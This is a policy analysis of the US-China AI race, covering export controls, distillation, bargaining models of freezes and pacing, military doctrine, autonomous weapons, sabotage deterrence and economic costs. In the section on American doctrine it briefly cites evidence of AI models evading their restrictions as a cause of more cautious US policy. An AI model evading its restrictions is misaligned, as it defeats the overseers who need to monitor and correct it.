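The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese models nevertheless stayed within 14 months of the frontier, and often much closer, which Qi attributes to better engineering and more efficient designs. Nobody can observe how close the models would have come with unlimited chips, so this record doesn't show that the controls failed. Qi also expects chip limits to hurt more from now on, because developers train agents through repeated attempts at tasks, which takes a lot of compute. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) suggests that China's lag could reach nine months and names export controls among the causes.

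Another cause is an American campaign against distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic said that teams connected with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It reported a larger operation in September. Qi notes that the Chinese companies have not confirmed all the details, and that outsiders can't tell how much distillation improved the companies' models.

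*Agreements Have a Clock* offers a way to think about the size of the effect. The follower advances both through its own research and through diffusion, meaning everything it learns from the leader. If the leader stops while the follower continues, the follower catches up in

T = ln(1 + *u*)/δ months,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. Diffusion fades as there is less left to learn, so a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to draw level. Those figures imply that *u* is about 3.9 and that diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress at the start. Without any diffusion, the same gap would take *u*/δ months to close, or about 29.

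By this calculation, a complete block on learning from American models would more than double the time China needed. In practice, no block would be complete, because knowledge also spreads through published research and the movement of staff. The figures of six and 12 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the calculation illustrates how much copying could matter but doesn't measure its actual effect.

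China's main advantages develop more slowly. It generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2024, which would help it run large data centres if it had enough chips. It also educates many of the world's AI researchers. The think tank MacroPolo found that among the top fifth of authors at a leading AI conference in 2022, 47 percent had earned their first degrees in China, but 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China. The AI Index found a similar division in 2026, with China producing 41 percent of top papers while the United States produced 50 notable models to China's 30.

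### What people on each side believe

American officials have sounded confident that the United States leads in AI but worried that China could overtake it. In May, Bessent described the Chinese as "substantially behind us" but with "a very advanced AI industry", according to The Star's *Bessent to CNBC* (2026). Six weeks later, he called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI, according to Seth's *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026).

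American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, Axios reported, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model shook that confidence. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) argues that China's strength lies in numbers, contrasting three leading American developers with dozens of capable Chinese ones, any of which might produce the next surprise.

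Chinese opinion is divided too. China Daily, a state newspaper, celebrated China's shrinking gap with the United States in October. Two months later, Huxiu warned that Chinese models had nearly lost their price advantage as well. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 points at $1.01 a task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. Qi fears that the American lead could become structural because American companies use their best models to build the next ones, but he says the evidence doesn't yet show that this has happened.

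If the leaders shared the views of Fedasiuk and Qi, both would be pessimistic about their own side and the zone would be wide. If they shared Bessent's confidence in May and China Daily's in October, it could be empty. None of these statements shows what Trump or Xi privately expects. An American who wants more support for the industry has a reason to stress how close China is, and a Chinese state newspaper has a reason to report success.

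The two sides may also want to win different things. Bessent talks about leading in frontier models. Qi is more hopeful about video generation, robotics and other fields where China's factories and large platforms may provide useful data. Each government could therefore correctly expect to win what it most wants. A limit on frontier models would then be easier to agree on than the example suggests, because China would give up less of what it wants by accepting one.

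### Whether the American lead makes talks possible

Bessent told an interviewer in May that the two countries could have a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was "in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). He also said that keeping that lead was "of utmost importance" and was the reason for Beijing's interest in guardrails (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026).

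In the bargaining model, a lead that both sides recognise only shifts the range of deals both would accept, but Bessent could still be right if the lead is obvious enough to settle a disagreement about the odds of winning. A follower that lowers its estimate of its own chance from 0.5 to 0.25 will accept a leader's share of up to 85 instead of 60, so a leader that demands 65 can then get a deal. A lead might also make talks politically safer for an American president, which the model leaves out.

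The events of 2026 give his theory little support. The two governments agreed to a dialogue in May, when CAISI put the gap at about eight months. They agreed on the incident channel in September, after Kimi K3 made the gap look much smaller, and Bessent announced the understanding on military AI in November, when American models were pulling away again. Agreement doesn't seem to have depended on the size of the lead. But all these terms required little of either government, and the United States was ahead on most measures throughout, so nobody has seen whether Washington would negotiate if it were behind.

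The longer record of nuclear history fits Bessent's theory poorly. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it offered under the Baruch Plan to give them up once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the plan would have stopped its programme while the Americans kept their weapons and knowledge until the last stage. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

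### Why a freeze divides the two countries

Moscow's 1946 objection also applies to a freeze on frontier AI, because whichever country is behind when the freeze starts stays behind. But the leader also loses out if its lead would otherwise have grown. Which side objects more depends on what the agreement freezes and how each side expects the race to develop.

| What the agreement freezes | Effect on the American lead | Who is likely to object |
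|---|---|---|
| Both countries' models, at one common ceiling | China can catch up to the ceiling | The United States |
| Each country's models, at their present level | The lead stays while both comply | China, unless it expects to fall further behind |
| Each country's stock of AI chips | The compute advantage stays, but models can still improve | China |
| Models only, while both keep adding chips | The lead stays, but a later race could go differently | Whichever expects to add chips more slowly |

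Suppose a permanent freeze at present levels would be worth 60 points to the leader and 40 to the follower. If both sides think the leader has a 0.75 probability of winning a race, racing is worth 65 points to the leader and 15 to the follower. The leader refuses the freeze because it would lose 5 points, even though the follower would gain 25. If both sides think the follower is catching up and put the leader's probability of winning at 0.45, racing is worth 35 points to the leader and 45 to the follower. The leader now wants the freeze, but the follower refuses because it expects to do better by racing.

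A growing American lead should therefore make Beijing more interested in a freeze and Washington less interested, even if Beijing resents being second. In both cases, some deals would leave both sides better off than racing, but this freeze is not one of them. Adding a concession worth five points, such as access to chips, would make the freeze better than racing for both.

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, a country that was behind in an arms race agreed to stay behind. The United States proposed that Japan have six tons of battleships for every ten American tons, and Japan asked for seven. American codebreakers then read a telegram in which Tokyo allowed its negotiators to settle for six if they had to, so the Americans held firm. Japan accepted six, along with a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific.

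Japan had good reason to accept the treaty's ratio, because the United States had a much larger economy and could have outbuilt it. The Americans gave up ships already under construction and a lead that was likely to grow, partly because Congress didn't want to pay for the construction. Resentment of the ratio grew in the Japanese navy, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. A freeze that locks in one side's advantage can be better than racing for both sides at first, but stop being so later.

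Pacing is a milder form of the same choice, because the leader can slow down without stopping. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research is never overtaken, although its lead shrinks. In the calibrated scenario, the follower's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability, so the leader would stay ahead even if it cut the share of compute it spends on capability research from 50 percent to about 0.9 percent.

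That result would surprise most American officials, and it depends on the assumption that China learns most of what it knows from American work. If China did more of its own research, the United States would have much less room to slow down. Still, the calculation is a fair reason to doubt the claim that any slowdown would let China win the race.

### Shifting power and who gains by waiting

Two governments can agree on the current balance of power and how it will change, and still fail to make a deal. The political scientist Robert Powell explained why in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). When power is about to shift quickly, the side that is gaining strength can't credibly promise not to use it. The declining side would accept good terms if it expected them to last, but it knows its rival will later demand more, so it may prefer to fight while it is still strong. Powell argued that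 this problem causes preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over territory that gives its owner an advantage.

A pause could create the same difficulty. Suppose both sides agree that the leader would have a 60% chance of winning a race today. During a one-year pause, the follower would build up its supply of chips. When the pause ended, either side could threaten to race unless it got new terms.

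If the leader's chance will then be 0.45, the follower will concede a leader's share of up to 55. That is more than the 50 the leader expects from racing now, so a pause can work. If the leader's chance will be 0.35, the follower will concede no more than 45, so the leader races at once, even though a lasting deal giving it any share between 50 and 70 would have been better for both. The threshold is 0.4, where the shift of 20 points equals the two sides' combined loss from racing.

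A pause could also shift power toward the leader. If American models kept improving in secret, or American companies added chips faster, the leader's chance after the pause might be 0.85. The leader would then demand at least 75, leaving the follower at most 25. The follower expects 30 from racing now, so it would refuse the pause.

A war fought today settles the dispute at today's odds, but an AI race takes years, and the odds change while it runs. A follower that is falling further behind can't lock in its present position simply by racing harder. It could do so only through a freeze that it trusted or by sabotaging the leader. By Powell's argument, a widening gap is therefore both a danger and an opportunity for a deal.

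Which country gains by waiting is uncertain. The best argument that the United States gains is that AI now speeds up AI research. Qi reports that METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR judged AI's own contribution to be the likely main cause. Anthropic has more compute and better models for this research than any Chinese company. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, the United States will give up more the later a freeze comes, so Beijing should want one soon.

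The argument for China relies on its supply of electricity and researchers, and on the hope that domestic chipmakers will catch up. These trends will take years to make a difference, so they give Beijing a reason to wait only if it believes the race will still be undecided by then.

If each government expects its position to improve with time, neither will hurry to sign an agreement that affects the race. Washington may also doubt that it needs one. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that strong export controls and very good protection of model files might let the United States manage frontier AI through its own laws, at least in the short term. The reports of distillation suggest that American companies have struggled to meet even part of that condition.

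### How knowledge of the gap affects risk-taking

Better information about the gap can end mutual optimism, but it can also make a race more reckless. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models a race in which each competitor trades safety for performance and a disaster harms everyone. It compares races in which competitors know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

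Competitors take fewer risks when they discover that they are far apart, because cutting corners is unlikely to change the winner, and more when they discover that they are close. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win. If governments behave like this, the comparisons published after Kimi K3's release would have encouraged recklessness, and the December comparisons would have discouraged it. An exchange of detailed test results between Washington and Beijing could have either effect, depending on how close it showed the two sides to be.

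*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence on how people behave when they can see exactly where they stand in a race. The experiment recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed it. Each played a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, and players who tied shared it.

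Unsafe choices raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything. For a player who always chose unsafe, that chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In a race of average length, two players would each expect 59 units if both always chose safe. If both always chose unsafe, each would expect about 61 units in the first group, 27 in the second and 7 in the third. The first group therefore faced a mild deadlock, while the other two would have done much better with mutual restraint. But restraint was fragile even at the highest risk, because a player who chose unsafe just once in nine rounds, against a partner who never did, would win the race with only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

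The 60 and 90 percent groups, which the researchers had planned to compare, showed practically no difference in how often people chose the unsafe option (Cohen's *d* = −0.03, where 0.2 counts as a small effect). People's general taste for risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, differed modestly from the other two (*d* = 0.34 and 0.32). The signs of the statistics indicate that it took more risks, as one would expect, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

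The opponent's last choice seemed to matter more. In the main analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people, when a player's own last choice was safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe. The planned statistical model gave a weaker result, about 1.3 times, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057).

The finding in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had just chosen safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.11). After making an unsafe choice themselves, players who were ahead took slightly more risks. All the results about rivals and position came from exploratory analysis, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading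 them as cause and effect.

The experiment lends some support to the idea that rivals copy each other's recklessness, which would make evidence of a rival's restraint useful. It can't show that such evidence would work between states, because no group had inspections, treaties or a way to talk. Players who took risks could also ruin only their own winnings, whereas a country that lost control of its AI could harm both countries. And the players were individuals competing for small sums over about ten rounds, with no advisers, companies or armed forces to answer to.

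## What each side's security doctrine wants AI for

In the 100-point example, each government cares only about its own points. Military planners rarely think that way, because a rival can turn its gains into weapons. Political scientists use the term relative gains for the value a state places on doing better than its rival. Caring about relative gains shrinks the zone of possible agreement even when both sides agree on the odds and fear the same disasters.

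### How rivalry shrinks the zone

Suppose each government judges an outcome by its own share minus *k* times its rival's. If *k* is 0, it cares only about its own share, and if *k* is 1, it cares only about the margin between the two. Racing still leaves the leader with 50 points and the follower with 30.

At *k* = 0.5, each side subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, so the leader values a race at 50 − 0.5 × 30 = 35. A deal that gives the leader a share *s* is worth *s* − 0.5 × (100 − *s*) to it, which reaches 35 when *s* is about 57. By the same calculation, the follower will accept a deal that gives the leader up to about 63. In general, neither side does worse than in a race if the leader's share is between (50 + 70*k*)/(1 + *k*) and (70 + 50*k*)/(1 + *k*).

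| *k* for both sides | Zone | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 to 70 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 54 to 66 | 12 |
| 0.5 | About 57 to 63 | About 7 |
| 1 | 60 only | 0 |

At *k* = 1 the rivalry is zero-sum. Both sides are indifferent between racing and a deal that gives the leader 60, and any other deal makes one of them worse off than racing. Fear of a shared disaster doesn't change this, because an equal loss leaves the margin between them the same. If racing adds 10 points of expected harm for each side, two governments with *k* = 0 could accept any deal that gives the leader between 40 and 80, while two governments with *k* = 1 could still accept only a deal at 60.

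No sane government would accept its own destruction just because its rival would be destroyed too, so *k* must fall as the threat to survival grows. Fear of extinction could therefore persuade even bitter rivals to accept limits that fear of an expensive accident might not.

Scholars disagree about what determines *k*, the weight a state gives to the gap between its rival's gains and its own. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states always care about the gap because a partner may later become an enemy. Robert Powell replied in 1991 that a state worries about the gap when its rival could profitably use force to exploit it. If Powell is right, *k* should be close to zero for incident alerts, which neither side could use to fight the other, and high for weapons that both militaries expect to use against each other.

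### American doctrine

In the opening statement of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), Donald Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Taken literally, this implies a *k* close to 1.

Four months later, in November, the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) treated superiority more as a means, describing economic and technological preeminence as the surest way to prevent a large war. It rejected global domination as an American goal but promised to stop others from achieving it. A government that wants preeminence in order to prevent war might accept another way to prevent it, if it believed one existed. But the strategy also counted it as a vital interest that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, "drive the world forward".

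The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) is the most useful text for judging limits on AI. Congress required the strategy, and the administration released it in August. It sets a goal of "clear technological superiority" undersea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in military AI and autonomy. It also accepts "cooperative mutual restraint" where this denies rivals an advantage and saves American resources for higher priorities. Its examples are the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on stationing weapons of mass destruction in space. American agencies are to keep assessing where restraint serves the country's interests and to stay ready in case others abandon it.

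Those examples all restrict particular weapons and leave the underlying science alone. A rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons would fit that pattern, but a pause on frontier development would not. The same strategy says that preparing for technological change "cannot mean halting technological progress", and it lists AGI as a source of both new opportunities and new threats. Pacing falls between a weapons rule and a pause, because it would slow development without halting it. *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (Willrich, 2026) reports that the strategy's final part, on protecting research, also names China as a threat.

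Military officials have been less patient. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that "speed wins". He wanted the newest commercial models available to the military within 30 days of public release. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI doesn't quite do what its users intend.

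Trump's own instructions in June were more careful. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) called for a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries but required AI systems that people can monitor and correct. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a real shift and attributes it partly to evidence of models evading their restrictions and partly to a dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude model to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk".

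This caution applies to how the armed forces use AI, not to how fast companies develop it. Limiting the pace of development would delay new models for both militaries, and the American military would probably lose more because it has priority access to the best ones. The United States would therefore have a military as well as a commercial reason to insist that any slowdown preserve its lead.

### Chinese doctrine

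Chinese military writers divide modern warfare into three stages. Mechanised forces rely on engines and armour, and "informatised" forces add sensors and networks. In "intelligentised" warfare, AI helps commanders decide and unmanned systems do much of the fighting. China's 2019 defence white paper described this last stage as approaching. At the October 2022 party congress, Xi Jinping called for faster work on unmanned, intelligent combat forces.

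The Communist Party's proposals of October 2025 for the 2026–2030 five-year plan repeated that aim and added defences against such forces. They also called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies, and for better governance of AI, but did not propose slowing AI development.

China has a particular reason to want AI in command. Its army last fought a major war in 1979, and its own press has complained for years about officers who can't judge a situation or make operational decisions. AI that advises commanders and runs realistic simulations could partly make up for this lack of experience. Hegseth's January strategy describes data from two decades of American combat operations as an advantage no other military can copy. A strict limit on AI in command would therefore help preserve an American advantage, and Beijing might want something in return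 for accepting it.

Xi introduced the broader doctrine, the "overall national security outlook", in 2014. It covers the economy, technology, data and now AI as well as armies and borders, but it puts political security first, which above all means the party's hold on power. The doctrine gives Beijing reasons to restrain AI that could cause disorder, and also to build its own AI so that it doesn't depend on foreigners.

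A party that cared only about its own survival would have a low *k* and could accept second place, because staying in power does not in itself require being ahead of a rival. But Chinese leaders see American power as a threat to the party's rule, so they have reason to care about the gap between the two countries if they think Washington would use its lead against them.

In its public proposals on AI governance, China asks for restraint and for equal rights to develop AI. Its December 2021 position paper on military AI urged the major powers not to seek absolute military advantage. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for human control and for keeping AI from terrorists. It also opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold other countries back. These positions suit a country that is behind, and they are compatible with equal ceilings on both countries'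 models but hard to reconcile with a freeze that leaves China second. They are also written for foreign readers. Chinese military authors have more openly described intelligentized warfare as a chance to overtake a stronger opponent.

| Limit | American doctrine | Chinese doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Permits | Permits |
| Keeping powerful models from non-state groups | Permits | Permits the aim, but favours open-source sharing |
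| Human control of nuclear weapons | Permits | Permits |
| Human control of other weapons | Permits loose versions | Permits loose versions |
| Testing before release | Permits at home; silent on foreign inspectors | Permits at home; silent on foreign inspectors |
| Pacing | Silent, but conflicts with the Pentagon's demand for speed | Silent |
| Verified pause | Rules out, if it means halting progress | Silent, but conflicts if it locks in an American lead |
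| Ban on superintelligence | Silent on a ban by name, but the goal of leading towards AGI conflicts with one | Silent |

Because published policy doesn't mention pacing, a leader can agree to it without reversing that policy, so it faces fewer formal obstacles than a pause. For the same reason, no ministry has instructions to pursue it.

### Autonomous weapons and the war over Taiwan

The United States and China both endorse human control of weapons, but each has defined the term so that it can keep the weapons it wants. A limit based on human control would therefore be harder to agree on than their shared endorsement suggests.

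The American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and sets out how officials must review and test the weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Trump's June memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days, but none was publicly known by early December.

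The same memorandum rescinded Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its guidance, which had forbidden agencies to remove people from decisions on using nuclear weapons. The public text of Trump's memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons, although a classified annex might. The Senate's draft defence bill would put a similar ban into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It would also require human judgment in planning attacks, without specifying how much. Even so, the committee that approved the bill in June urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

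China's definition is looser still. In a July 2022 paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Such a weapon must be lethal, run without any human involvement from start to finish, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that chose its own targets but could be switched off would therefore be acceptable.

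A stricter rule would also be hard to check. Some American weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. An inspector would learn what such a weapon could do but not how its operators would use it in a war.

Both militaries think most about a war over Taiwan. China claims the island and has never renounced force. The United States aims to deter an attack, ideally by keeping what its 2025 strategy calls "military overmatch". Its main reason is Taiwan's position between Northeast and Southeast Asia, though the island's dominance of chip production also matters. Each side therefore has a specific use for a lead in military AI, which raises *k* for any limit that would affect the fighting.

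Both sides would jam radio links in such a war. A drone that needs a person's approval to fire becomes useless when it loses its link, while one that selects its own targets can keep operating. Commanders would therefore most want to drop human control in the situation where it would restrain these weapons most.

American plans since the Shenzhen understanding on military AI show little sign of restraint. Ten days after Scott Bessent described the understanding on television, Pentagon officials set 1 October 2027 as the date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. This is compatible with the understanding, because a person can still pilot an unmanned aircraft or order its launch, but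 it suggests that the Pentagon doesn't expect the understanding to restrict its drone forces.

Taiwan matters less for limits on frontier models. A drone can find a ship with a small model that a pause on frontier training wouldn't affect, so both governments could accept a pause and keep their drone forces. Frontier models are more useful for hacking, intelligence and planning. One of Hegseth's projects, for example, is to develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Human control of nuclear weapons is easy for both sides to accept, and *k* hardly matters there, because neither would improve its chances in the Taiwan Strait by letting a machine start a nuclear war.

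### The threat of sabotage

A government that believed its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage might act before the race ended. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, built a theory of deterrence on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

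Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang began from the claim that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. A threatened state would therefore try to stop the project. Its spies could tamper with training, its hackers could attack power or cooling systems, and its missiles could destroy the data centres. Because each state knows that its rivals can do this, none expects a bid for dominance to succeed. They thought relations between the AI powers already worked this way, and they wanted governments to make them more stable by spelling out which actions would bring which response and by building data centres away from cities.

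A credible threat of sabotage would widen the zone by making a race less attractive to both sides. Suppose sabotage has a 30 percent chance of stopping both projects, in which case nobody wins the prize. The leader then expects 0.7 × 60 − 10 = 32 points from racing and the follower expects 0.7 × 40 − 10 = 18, so the zone widens from 20 points to 50 and now runs from 32 to 82.

Sabotage has this effect only if it destroys part of the prize. If it only swapped the two sides' odds, lowering the leader's chance from 0.6 to 0.4, the zone would move to between 30 and 50 and stay 20 points wide. The threat would then improve the follower's terms without making a deal more likely. Sabotage also doesn't have this effect when both governments care only about the margin between them, because their zone is a single point either way.

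If the threat of attack worked perfectly, neither government would race even without a treaty. An agreement on pacing or a pause would still reduce the risk that one side attacked by mistake.

Mistakes are likely because the warning signs are hard to read. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its chips are computing. Researchers can also make a decisive advance in software or spread one training run over many sites. There is also no obvious line between a bid for dominance and an ordinary new product. If governments set a low threshold for attacking, they will attack harmless projects, but with a high threshold they may notice the dangerous one too late.

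An attack could also start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing and think it especially plausible when a country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. During a crisis over Taiwan, American officials might interpret a cyberattack on data centres as the start of an invasion.

The danger of escalation makes the threat less believable. Few American leaders would expect China to risk nuclear war by firing missiles at Virginia to stop a training run. They would expect it only if they thought Beijing considered AI decisive, and a Chinese leader who shared James Fearon's view that AGI would not overcome nuclear deterrence would have no reason to take the risk. Covert sabotage is much more believable, but its effects don't last. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the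 United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and later enriched more uranium than before.

American policy also works against this kind of deterrence, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to help companies strengthen the physical and digital security of their data centres. The August strategy calls for spreading critical functions over separate sites, so that an enemy would have to solve several hard problems at once. These are sensible defences against theft and terrorism, but the better they work, the less either side needs to fear sabotage.

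Each government can expect some covert interference if it races, which most likely lowers both no-agreement values by only a few points. The wide zone in the example requires a threat that both sides believe, and neither government has publicly made such a threat.

### Whether doctrine is only posture

One objection is that doctrine is weak evidence of what leaders would accept. Officials write these documents to win budgets, push slow bureaucracies and impress rivals. Hegseth wrote his memorandum to tell his own staff to stop delaying, so it was unlikely to discuss the benefits of restraint. American doctrine also changed in tone in little more than a year, from Trump's call for unchallenged dominance to officials' acceptance of mutual restraint in some areas.

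The reply is partly right, but doctrine also creates interests that remain after the doctrine changes. Hegseth's strategy required new AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". A new command will have a commander, a budget and suppliers who would lose out if a treaty restricted its weapons. Rivals have to plan for these forces even if they discount the rhetoric.

If China's preferences partly depend on what it thinks the United States wants, Washington could change them. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that Chinese leaders would have more room to take precautions with AI if they believed that the United States didn't mean to undermine their authority. If the Chinese Communist Party instead saw American AI as a threat to its existence, it might cut corners on safety, unite its industry behind one national champion or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan.

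They judged in April 2025 that the party did not yet see AI that way. That may have changed. In September 2026, China's minister of state security described American models as serious risks to critical infrastructure.

In the example, reassurance would benefit the country that gives it. Suppose the American *k* is 0.5 and the Chinese *k* is 1. The leader demands about 57 and the follower will concede up to 60, so the zone is about 3 points wide. If reassurance lowers the Chinese *k* to 0, the follower will concede up to 70 and the zone grows to about 13 points, with all the new terms favouring the leader.

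The 2025 US security strategy already contains some of what Brundage and Werner asked for. It rejects global domination and promises good relations with other countries without imposing democracy on them. But Trump has also demanded a decisive advantage over all adversaries, and a cautious Chinese planner will prepare for that. Actions would be more convincing than promises. Brundage and Werner suggest large-scale funding for security fixes to open-source software, which would protect both Chinese and American users. Publishing the new directive on autonomous weapons would also help, if it contained real restrictions.

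Even if Washington's reassurance were sincere, Beijing would have to worry about how a later administration might use the lead, because a president can't bind the next one. Brundage and Werner want Washington to promise that it won't use AI to intrude on other countries' dominion. That promise would be least convincing over Taiwan, where a lead matters most, because Beijing regards the island as part of its dominion and the United States wants military superiority there to deter an attack.

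## What limits would cost each economy

A government that trusted its rival would still have to consider what a limit would cost its own economy. That cost depends largely on whether the limit slows new frontier models or restricts models that people already use. Pacing, a verified pause and a ban on superintelligence slow new models. A rule that keeps powerful models from non-state groups can also restrict existing ones. American companies experienced this in 2026, when export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks.

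Most of AI's economic value over the next few years may come from models that already exist. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found that American firms were adopting AI quickly, but that most still used it lightly or not at all. It also found that AI's effect on national productivity had been small so far. These firms could gain a lot by making better use of today's models, and developers could still make those models cheaper under a limit on capability.

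Some of AI's benefits depend on stronger models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a long pause would delay those cures.

### A break-even rule

A delay pays for a country if

Δ*p* × *L* > *G* + *A*,

where Δ*p* is the fall in the probability of a catastrophe, *L* is what the country would lose in one, *G* is the output it gives up by waiting, and *A* is the value of any lead it gives up.

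In an example with invented figures, a country produces $30 trillion a year, and a catastrophe would cost it one year's output. Delaying new frontier models for a year would cost it $150 billion in output. If its rival does not delay, the country would also lose a lead worth $150 billion. Restricting models already in use would cost another $750 billion.

| What the country does | Output given up | Lead given up | Fall in probability needed |
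|---|---|---|---|
| Delays new models alone | $150 billion | $150 billion | 1 percentage point |
| Delays new models together with its rival, keeping its lead | $150 billion | None | 0.5 points |
| Also restricts models in use, together with its rival | $900 billion | None | 3 points |

A joint delay needs a smaller reduction in risk to justify it than a delay by one country does, and it reduces the risk more. If each country's companies create half the risk, and a joint delay lowers the probability by 0.8 percentage points, a delay by one country lowers it by only 0.4. In that case, only the joint delay is worth its economic cost.

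Whether the joint delay is worthwhile depends more on beliefs about the risk of catastrophe than on economics. For a government that values survival at ten years of economic output, the delay is justified if it reduces that risk by as little as 0.05 percentage points.

### What the United States has at stake

In February 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were planning about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it on data centres and their equipment. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter and that investment in computers and related equipment jumped 37.4 percent.

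These figures overstate how much the economy depends on AI, because American companies import most of the equipment and imports don't add to GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's model to simulate the economy without the boom. He estimated that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent with the accompanying rise in share prices. He left out any gains in productivity, which he thinks are small so far.

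Torsten Slok of the investment company Apollo gives a much larger figure, crediting AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Slok's figure is a share of the growth rate. Furman's is the better guide to what the country would lose if the boom ended, because it is the total change in the level of output after allowing for imports and higher interest rates.

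He expects a reversal to undo roughly the same 0.6 percent, but faster. In a $30 trillion economy that is about $180 billion, close to the hypothetical cost of a year's delay. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports a similar forecast, which depends on demand for AI services staying strong. Pacing should cost less than a full reversal, because companies would still need data centres to run the models they have.

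The greater economic danger is a fall in the stock market. Seven technology companies, led by Nvidia, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 index at the end of 2025, and part of that value depends on investors' hopes for models that don't exist yet. A limit could destroy those hopes in a day, even if all existing products kept running.

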